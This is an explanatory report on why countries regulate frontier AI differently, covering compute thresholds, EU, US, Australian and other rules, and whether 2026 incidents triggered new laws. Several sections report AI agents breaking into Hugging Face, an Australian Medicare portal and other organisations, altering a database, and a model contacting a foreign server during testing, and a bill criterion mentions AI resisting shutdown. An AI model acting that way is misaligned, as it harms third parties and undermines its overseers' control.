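# What Drives National Regulation of Frontier AI, and Why Countries Differ

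## What rules on frontier AI do countries have, and what does it mean to say that something drives them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions without separate training for each task. Chatbots run on such models, as do software agents, which carry out long series of steps on a computer by themselves. Only a few companies work at this level, most of them American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI follow closely.

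Governments began writing rules for frontier AI models in 2023. That October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which introduced a threshold based on computing power, and Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit days later. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, and leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. California and New York enacted frontier AI laws later that year, and South Korea's AI statute took effect in January 2026. The Trump administration set up voluntary schemes in the following months.

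Rules on frontier AI differ a good deal between jurisdictions (bodies with the power to make law, whether a country, the EU or a US state). A company that releases the same model worldwide risks an EU fine of up to 3% of its global turnover, while Japan's AI statute contains no fines for companies.

### How a law picks out a frontier model

A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary today, so a law on frontier AI needs a test for which models it covers. Legislators have mostly used training compute, the size of the developer, or what the model can do.

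Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Much of its appeal is that engineers can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Lighter duties on documentation and copyright start at 10^23 FLOP. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

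That factor of ten changes how many models are covered. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, counts three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, based on estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The three are xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, all released in 2025. The count is probably too low, because developers seldom publish how much compute they used and the three do not include Anthropic's Mythos, which the company released to a restricted group in April 2026.

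A compute threshold is also only a proxy for danger. Better training methods can put the same abilities into a smaller model. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised roughly this objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter frontier AI bill. The EU partly addresses the problem by letting its regulator designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. A draft of California's later law took a slower approach, in which the attorney general would have reported to the legislature and waited for a new statute, but legislators removed that provision.

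Some laws add a test of the developer's size. In California and New York, the full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups and universities. Some bills instead use spending on computing. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, while a pending Michigan bill combines thresholds of $5 million for a single model and $100 million across a developer's models over twelve months. CSIS reads the $5 million figure as an attempt to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a reported training cost of $6 million. Revenue and spending are easy to audit, but these tests can miss a dangerous model built by a small company.

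A capability test directly measures what worries governments. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, officials must develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order contains no compute or revenue figure.

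Outsiders cannot tell exactly which models the resulting framework covers. Officials presented it to leading companies in August and do not plan to publish it, as the *Fortune* reporter Nolan (2026) found in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Her sources said it covers closed, state-of-the-art models that present national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, appear to fall outside it.

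Capability tests can be public, though. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a pending bill to ban "superintelligence". The bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Somebody would still have to measure those abilities before release.

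### The rules in December 2026

Every jurisdiction has more than one policy instrument. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions and treats each one's policy as a portfolio of statutes, guidance, standards and funding, because comparing only the best-known documents can hide both strengths and gaps. The table below is less complete and lists only the main instrument relevant to frontier models in each jurisdiction. "Binding" here means a legal duty with a penalty behind it.

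| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Force | Covers | Core duties | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | Binding | Full duties: models above 10^25 FLOP or designated by the regulator. Light duties: from 10^23 | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | AI Office of the European Commission | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
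| US federal government | Executive Order 14409; White House Accord | Voluntary | Models that the NSA director designates; six companies that signed the Accord | Early government access for up to 30 days; internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | None | June 2026 (order); September 2026 (Accord) |
| California | SB 53 | Binding | Models above 10^26 FLOP; full duties above $500 million revenue | Public safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | Attorney general | January 2026 |
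| New York | RAISE Act | Binding | Same thresholds as California | Similar to California, with more detail; incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney general; new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Binding | Frontier developers and their outside evaluators | Similar to California, plus a compulsory outside evaluation | State authorities | Approved by mid-2026 |
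| China | Interim Measures on generative AI services | Binding | Generative AI services open to the public, whatever the model's size | Content controls, lawful training data; security assessment and filing for services that can sway public opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | August 2023 |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute; testing by the AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Developers that agree to give access | None specific to frontier models | None for frontier models; sector regulators apply existing law | Institute founded November 2023 |
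| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Binding | Safety duties: models above 10^26 FLOP that meet further criteria | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring, reports to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT | January 2026 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Statute without penalties for companies | Businesses that develop or use AI | Cooperation with government policy and information requests | Cabinet-level AI headquarters, through guidance and publicity | 2025 |

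California's SB 53 should have taken effect on 1 January 2026, because Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025 and an ordinary California statute takes effect on the 1 January after it is signed. CSIS gives the date as January 2027, which fits New York's law.

In 2026 the EU delayed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk systems", meaning uses of AI in areas such as recruitment, credit and medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act's separate duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can also evaluate a model and restrict access to the market, and its fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

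The US federal row combines two arrangements, an order made in June and the Accord of 29 September. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Accord's signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (the current name of xAI). *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists the Accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House and the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards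 for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, as Keith (2026) noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The most prominent proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July that would cover developers training models with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill's sponsors are still rewriting the clause on preemption, which is when federal law displaces state law.

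US federal policy on AI safety is voluntary, but the US government also has compulsory powers over AI. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, it issued an export control directive that blocked access to two Anthropic models for people who are not US citizens. CSIS records both the order and the directive. A table with one row for each government obscures such differences between a country's policies.

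### Five ways for rules to differ

Rules on frontier AI can differ in at least five ways: whether they bind, whom they cover (scope), what they require (duties), when they apply (timing), and who enforces them with what powers (enforcement). Two jurisdictions can match on one of these and differ widely on another, as the EU and California do, so "stricter" and "looser" are too imprecise for comparing them.

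California and the EU both have binding rules, and the duties overlap heavily. In each place, a large developer must have a written safety framework, assess its models for severe risks, take steps against those risks and report serious incidents. CSIS found the first three duties in all nine frameworks it compared, while incident reporting was common but not universal. California allows 15 days for most incident reports and 24 hours where life is in imminent danger. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for lesser harms. The Code also covers risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation, which Californian law leaves out.

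The EU and California differ much more in scope. CSIS counts about eighteen models subject to the EU's full duties and three subject to California's, and the EU can add smaller models by designation. The EU's duties took effect five months before California's, but California could penalise developers from January 2026 and the Commission only from August. The two differ most in enforcement. The Commission can take a model off the market across the EU, whereas California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

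CSIS concludes that the nine frameworks converge on how to govern a model but diverge on what to govern. That seems right about their texts, but the nine include a vetoed bill, two bills still in committee, a set of company pledges and a proposal by Anthropic, so we can infer little about legal force from their similarities. Prabhakar and colleagues record legal force separately for this reason. Signatories of the White House Accord, for instance, promise to hire an outside auditor, which is more than California requires, but the Accord has no penalty for breaking that promise.

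Enforcement in practice also differs from enforcement on paper. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The same newsletter carries an open letter in which civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. South Korea has moved more slowly, and its ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before any fines.

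The five dimensions also show changes that a count of laws would miss. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul reduced the penalties to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban.

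### Triggers, pressures and filters

A driver is a factor whose change would raise or lower the chance, strictness or speed of a rule, other things equal. For example, public fear of AI drove a law if less fear would have made the law less likely, weaker or later. Since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, the evidence has to come from comparing places or periods, or from following one decision closely through its drafts, meetings and votes, which political scientists call process tracing.

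Drivers of regulation explain different things, and many arguments about regulation go wrong because people treat an explanation of one thing as an explanation of another. Suppose that criminals use an AI model to shut down ports in two countries on the same day. In both countries, voters demand action and software exporters ask for restraint. Within six months, one country has a licensing law and the other has published guidelines. The attack is the trigger, which explains why both countries acted when they did but not why their rules differ. Voters and exporters supply pressure, and they push the rules in opposite directions. A filter explains why similar demands led to a law in one country and guidelines in the other. Perhaps one government controls its legislature and the other does not, or one already has a regulator that can take on the problem.

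Some factors have more than one role. An election can exert pressure by showing what voters want, and it can also alter the filter by changing who can block a bill.

Evidence that an event triggered a decision comes mostly from dates. The event has to come before the decision, and the decision has to depart from the timetable that existed before the event. It also helps if officials cite the event in their papers, but less than it might seem, because politicians like to attach a dramatic event to a bill they already wanted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on 2 August the European Commission gained its power to fine model developers. The timing was a coincidence, because EU legislators had written the August date into the Act in 2024.

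If pressure from an interest group drives regulation, rules should move in the direction the group wants. When a group wants weaker rules, drafts should loosen after it gains influence and tighten after it loses some, and jurisdictions where it is strong should have weaker rules than similar ones where it is absent. Successive drafts show which way a text moved and when. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to California's SB 53 in July 2025, for example, and removed it before the final text. The drafts alone do not show who pushed for these changes. Identifying them requires letters, meeting records or testimony, and ideally some evidence that legislators would otherwise have kept the requirement.

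The best way to test a filter is to compare jurisdictions that faced the same event and similar demands but have different institutions. It also helps to find the stage at which the form of a rule changed. In New York, the large changes came after the legislature voted and before the governor signed, which suggests examining the governor's role. A filter should also affect rules on other subjects. For example, if a country's habit of working through guidance explains its AI policy, the same habit should appear in how it regulates finance or chemicals.

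The weakest common form of evidence is a correlation between two things that are both rising. AI models have become more capable every year, and legislatures have passed more AI laws, so the two series correlate strongly, but so would almost any two series that grew over the same period. If two unrelated yearly figures each rise by one unit a year, with random variation around the trend (a standard deviation of one unit), the expected correlation between them over n years is roughly V/(V + 1), where V = (n² − 1)/12 is the variance of the years. For ten years, V is 8.25 and the correlation is about 0.9, which would be considered very strong in most fields.

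One remedy is to compare year-to-year changes instead of totals. In the invented example, those changes have an average correlation of zero. But this method can miss real effects, because laws take years to pass and an effect may appear long after its cause. A more reliable approach is to find a possible cause that rose in one jurisdiction and stayed flat in a similar one, then check whether their rules diverged.

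## Do new capabilities and serious incidents trigger regulation?

Many people who follow AI policy expect governments to regulate seriously only after something goes badly wrong. Political scientists have spent decades studying how shocks affect lawmaking in other fields, and two of their theories lead to different predictions for AI.

### Focusing events and policy windows

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Such disasters are focusing events, meaning sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. Much of this pressure comes from organised groups. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their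 field. They can also lead interest groups to mobilise and try to widen or contain the issue.

Some disasters change policy much more than others. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 did visible damage, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The effects of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant were intangible, and politicians had already taken sides on nuclear power. Birkland concludes that the accident had less concrete policy results.

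John Kingdon gave events a smaller role in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which he based on interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. He described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often years before any politician wants them. The political stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in the national mood. A new law becomes likely when someone joins a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment during a "policy window", which usually closes quickly. An accident can open a window without warning, but other windows open on schedule, for example when an existing law is about to expire.

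Kingdon counted powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences, as well as crises, as focusing events. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad and prefers to define a focusing event as a sudden and unpredictable event that "bowls over everything on the agenda".

Birkland's theory predicts that a visible and harmful AI incident will push AI up the agenda and set off a contest between groups. An incident with invisible harm, such as unauthorised access to some files, should do less. Kingdon's theory predicts that an incident will lead to a law where a proposal is ready and the people in power want it. Elsewhere, it will lead mostly to speeches. If Kingdon is right, the new law should also closely resemble proposals made before the incident.

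Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that Kingdon's theory struggles to explain why policy on a prominent issue can stay the same for years. In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained this stability by arguing that a stable "policy monopoly" can control both how people define an issue and who gets to decide it, so little changes until the monopoly breaks down.

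### ChatGPT and the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal would have regulated AI mainly according to how it was used and had no provisions for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, were still negotiating the text.

EU legislators had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, only six days after the release, and that text already contained articles on general-purpose AI, which governments could not have drafted and agreed in that time. However, the articles left most of the substance to a later Commission decision. After ChatGPT became popular, Parliament went further, and its position of June 2023 set out specific duties for developers of "foundation models",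 a common name at the time for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council then wrote a separate chapter on such models, including the extra duties above 10^25 FLOP, and reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, also dates the chapter to after ChatGPT's surge in popularity.

ChatGPT changed what the AI Act covers, but it did not cause the EU to legislate on AI. Without it, the final law would probably have contained something closer to the Council's thin articles. This fits Kingdon's theory better than Birkland's. ChatGPT was not a calamity, but any legislator who tried it had personal experience of it, and legislators could easily respond through a bill already under negotiation.

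Other governments also acted within a year of ChatGPT's release. Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot after about four months, and could act quickly because it used existing powers. China's Interim Measures took effect after 258 days, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 after 334 days.

### Did public attention lead to rules?

A 2026 analysis on the web forum LessWrong tried to measure this link using data from 2015 to 2025. It combined news articles from GDELT (a worldwide news database), search interest from Google Trends, and a hand-coded list of regulatory events. The number of AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to 1.00 a month afterwards. That rise coincided with the largest spike in searches and the most positive sustained coverage of AI in the data. If alarming news were the main cause of regulation, we would expect the rise to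 coincide with negative coverage.

The author also tested whether earlier values of one series helped to predict later values of another. Search interest predicted more positive coverage (p = 0.006), but coverage did not predict search interest (p = 0.905). This suggests that journalists followed the public's interest in AI more than they created it, though both may have reacted to new products. Once the author accounted for search interest, the volume of coverage added nothing to predictions of regulation.

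The tests were inconclusive on whether public attention predicts regulation, which is the link that matters most here. Laws, coverage and capabilities may all just have been rising at the same time.

The list is also short. The reported rates imply about 14 events before ChatGPT and 37 after it, so a few debatable entries could change the results. Another coder might well have chosen different events, and the analysis is one person's work and has not been peer reviewed. It supports the claim that regulation sped up after ChatGPT, but provides little evidence about why.

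### What AI agents reached in 2026

The incidents of 2026 allow a better test, because they have dates and governments responded to them individually.

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The agent reached non-public files, but OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

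Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August incident report. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta and Google have also disclosed cases. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) describes other incidents in which agents reached a research organisation's non-public data and altered a third party's database.

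*Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies often disclosed these incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. This makes the incidents unusual focusing events, because one criterion in *Focusing Event*, a short reference text, is that policymakers and the public learn of the event at the same time. In the Medicare case, OpenAI noticed the breach in August and told the Australian government in September. The public heard about it on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it (UA.News, *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security*, 2026). The date of disclosure therefore matters more than the date of the breach for judging political effects.

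The table lists the main government measures from June to November 2026 and compares their timing with the incidents.

| Date | Measure | Relation to the incidents | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | US executive order on early government access to models | Came before any public disclosure | In force, voluntary |
| 23 July | "Kill switch" bill in the US House | Direct response to Hugging Face | Not law |
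| 2 August | European Commission gains power to fine model developers | None; legislators set the date in 2024 | In force, binding |
| August | Australian parliamentary inquiry into AI | After Hugging Face, before the Medicare disclosure | Has given early advice |
| 14 September | Press reports of a Senate draft with power to block unsafe models | Partial; a researcher's resignation also mattered | Not law |
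| 29 September | White House Accord | Probable response | In force, voluntary |
| 10 November | Australia accepts 18 recommendations | Direct response to the Medicare breach | Bill due in 2027 |
| 10 November | American AI Security Act introduced in the US House | Probable response | In committee |
| 12 November | White House task force discusses incident reporting | Direct response | No standard yet |
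| 13 November | First EU leaders' summit on AI | Partial; investment was a main topic | No new rule |

### Australia: a law already on the way

Australia shows the clearest effect. Before the Medicare breach, the government was mostly reviewing how existing laws apply to AI. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, describes reviews of copyright, healthcare and software for medical devices. Parliament also set up a bipartisan inquiry in August, a month before it could have known about the breach.

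After the disclosure, the government commissioned a rapid review of the incident. The parliamentary committee gave early advice on 12 October, citing the breach as evidence that Australia needed stronger safeguards. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies who would report safety findings and incidents. The committee also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

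On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations and announced a safety regulator that could evaluate models and impose "significant penalties". *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that the review also proposed a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) also describes plans for a dedicated regulator with significant penalties.

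These are still promises. Recommendation 3, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound safety reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

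Mayger also reports that the government was already drafting AI bills and will add the regulator to them. The breach therefore seems to have added content to legislation that was already on the way, much as ChatGPT did with the AI Act. We do not know how much of that content the government would have included without the breach.

The harm was small, and Albanese called the breach minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Under Birkland's theory, an incident with so little visible damage should have had a weak effect. The target may have mattered more, since it was a government website connected to a nationwide health programme. The apparent gap in the law probably mattered too. HeadTopics writes that the agent broke no current law, but gives little evidence for this. The police said they had not opened an investigation because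 nobody had formally reported a crime, which does not settle whether there was one.

### The United States: many bills and a voluntary accord

The US executive order of 2 June and a frontier AI bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced that month both came before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have caused either. Crowell & Moring list the bill among the proposals before Congress.

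On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure, some House members responded to the attack with a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

The causes of the Senate's activity in September are less clear. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. People familiar with the talks told the news site Semafor that the main motivation was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI was getting out of control, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The incidents may still have made senators more receptive to the researcher's warning. Days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate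 draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the American AI Security Act in September, after the incidents, and introduced it in November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release for a 30-day review, which officials could extend by another 30 days. The bill would build on the June order by making compulsory what the order left voluntary. Kingdon's theory predicts this kind of continuity.

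President Trump instead chose another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord of 29 September. He signed it with the heads of the six companies five days after Australia's announcement and after two months of disclosures about rogue agents. The timing suggests that the incidents contributed, though it doesn't show which ones. They may also have influenced the Accord's content, since its internal controls and outside audits go beyond the early access in the June order.

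The US approach remained voluntary after the incidents, however. Trump had chosen that approach in June, and he has objected to anything that might hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). AP adds that the Accord did not rule out later regulation, while Trump encouraged the companies to regulate themselves.

Federal policy may change next on incident reporting. On 12 November, the White House's AI task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, and ways for banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Constantin notes that a 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. In Kingdon's terms, the scheduled expiry opened a policy window, which happened to come soon after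 the incidents.

Members of both parties kept up the pressure. On 18 November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, asking for strong security standards for autonomous agents. Their letter cited incidents including rogue AI disrupting banking services and a Chinese model trying to contact a server in China during testing, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026).

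Congress had still not agreed on a law by early December. AP found no consensus on which core ideas a bill should include, or on whether it should override state laws. It was also unclear how far existing law applied. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether the main US anti-hacking statute or consumer protection rules could make companies liable for what their agents do.

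The political stream may soon change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting. A new cross-party caucus in the House also plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. But Trump can still veto any bill that Congress passes.

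### Europe: using rules that already existed

The EU already had binding rules when the incidents became public, so it responded first by using them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the incidents as the first test of enforcement. As part of the EU's response, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November. An incident can increase regulatory activity without leading to a new law.

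EU leaders held their first AI summit in Dublin on 13 November. It took place amid alarm about rogue agents, but the agenda also covered funding and catching up with the United States and China, according to The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit*. The announcements afterwards were mostly about investment. Leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

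Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called for more action on unauthorised AI agents in October (Collins, 2026, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*). No statute had followed by December.

### Do binding rules need a disaster first?

Governments can adopt binding AI rules without a disaster happening first. China's Interim Measures, the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all became law before the Hugging Face attack, and none followed an AI disaster comparable to the Exxon Valdez spill.

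A weaker claim is that governments need a disaster before they adopt strict rules, such as a power to stop a dangerous model from reaching the market. American experience gives this some support. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models. Proposals for federal powers to block or shut down models then gained support after the incidents of 2026. But the EU adopted a law in 2024 that lets the Commission restrict a model's access to the market. So the weaker claim holds at most where opponents of strict rules can block them.

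The history of other industries seems to support the claim that serious incidents trigger regulation, partly because people are more likely to remember disasters that led to laws than disasters that changed little or laws that no single disaster prompted. US aviation is a mixed case. Crashes were already common by 1926, but the industry itself lobbied for that year's Air Commerce Act because it believed that flying could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards.

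Even in the classic examples, the law passed after an incident had often been proposed before it. In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred Americans, and Congress passed a much stronger drug law the next year. Legislators had introduced the first version of that law in 1933, so the deaths helped end five years of delay but did not prompt the original proposal.

It is also too early to say that the incidents of 2026 failed to produce binding rules in the United States, because legislation can take more than a year to follow an incident. The Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act about seventeen months later, in August 1990. The same interval after the Hugging Face attack ends in December 2027.

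## Does competition between states loosen or tighten the rules?

Governments react to each other as well as to incidents. Opponents of strict AI laws often argue that developers will move elsewhere and a less careful country will take the lead. By this reasoning, competition for AI companies weakens rules everywhere, in a "race to the bottom". The opposing argument is that rivalry will lead to more control. If the best AI models give a country military and economic power, its government will want to decide who can use them, much as it does with missile technology.

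### The race to the bottom

The idea that competition between states loosens rules is much older than AI. In 1933, US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis complained that American states had weakened their company laws to attract incorporations, in a race "not of diligence but of laxity". A company could incorporate in a lenient state and still do business in strict ones, so the strict states lost fees and gained little protection.

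Developers often cannot avoid frontier AI rules by basing themselves elsewhere. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers its model in the EU, so OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, would have to give up its European customers to escape it. A jurisdiction with strict rules may still lose, for example, investment in start-ups or early access to new products.

Politicians may overestimate how much regulation harms competitiveness. When the economist Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed research on US environmental rules in 1995, they found little evidence that the rules had greatly harmed American manufacturers' ability to compete. The comparison with AI is imperfect because software companies can move more easily than steelworks. But governments can still race to the bottom if they believe strict rules would drive companies away, even if no company moves.

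### A game with two states

A simple game shows when each argument should hold. States A and B each choose strict or light rules for AI developers. The payoffs in the table represent everything a state cares about, including jobs, investment and safety. Each cell lists A's payoff first. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| | B chooses strict rules | B chooses light rules |
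|---|---|---|
| **A chooses strict rules** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A chooses light rules** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B is strict, state A gets 3 from strict rules and 4 from light ones, because light rules attract some of B's industry. If B is light, A gets 0 from strict rules and 1 from light ones. Light rules give A a higher payoff whatever B does, which makes them a dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both states choose light rules and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were strict.

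Now suppose that light rules also carry an expected loss from accidents, c, for the state that adopts them, equal to the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. If B is strict, A gets 3 from strict rules and 4 − c from light ones. If B is light, A gets 0 from strict rules and 1 − c from light ones. In both cases strict rules give the higher payoff once c exceeds 1, so they become the dominant strategy. Neither state then needs a treaty or trust in the other to adopt them.

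Much of the disagreement about competition is therefore about the size of c. If an incident raises both governments' estimates of c from 0.9 to 1.1, both should switch from light rules to strict ones, so a visible accident could stop a race to the bottom even if it did little damage.

Harm that falls abroad does not have this effect. Suppose a state's light rules create an expected cost of 0.5 at home and 4 in the other country. If both states choose light rules, each gets 1 − 0.5 − 4 = −3.5, far worse than the 3 each would get if both were strict. But A suffers the 4 from B's light rules whatever A decides, so this cost does not affect A's choice. A compares only its gain of 1 from light rules with its own cost of 0.5, and light rules still dominate. The Medicare breach in Australia was a small example of harm abroad.

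States can sometimes escape this trap because they make the choice repeatedly. In the original game, without accident costs, suppose each state stays strict until the other turns light, then stays light for good. A state that turns light first gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). If it values a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff today, staying strict is worthwhile when 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, or δ is at least one third. So even fairly impatient governments could keep to strict rules. But each would need to see what the other was doing, and a government cannot easily observe how a foreign company trains and tests its models.

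### What happens when companies also make choices

The companies in this game do nothing except follow light rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model companies that make choices of their own in the journal article *AI regulation* (2025).

The model begins with a "local game" inside one jurisdiction. The government decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company complies or tries to evade the rules. The government can tolerate evasion or respond with more enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad. Finally, a company can leave the market. The game can end with no regulation, compliance, a mix of compliance and evasion across companies, or companies withdrawing. Compliance is more likely when evasion costs more than compliance or when companies fear that evasion will lead to harsher rules.

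In the "global game", several governments and companies interact. Companies can exploit differences between countries' rules, which economists call regulatory arbitrage. They can also use the threat of leaving to shape the rules, which can lead to regulatory capture. Lancieri and colleagues think the French developer Mistral partly achieved this in the EU.

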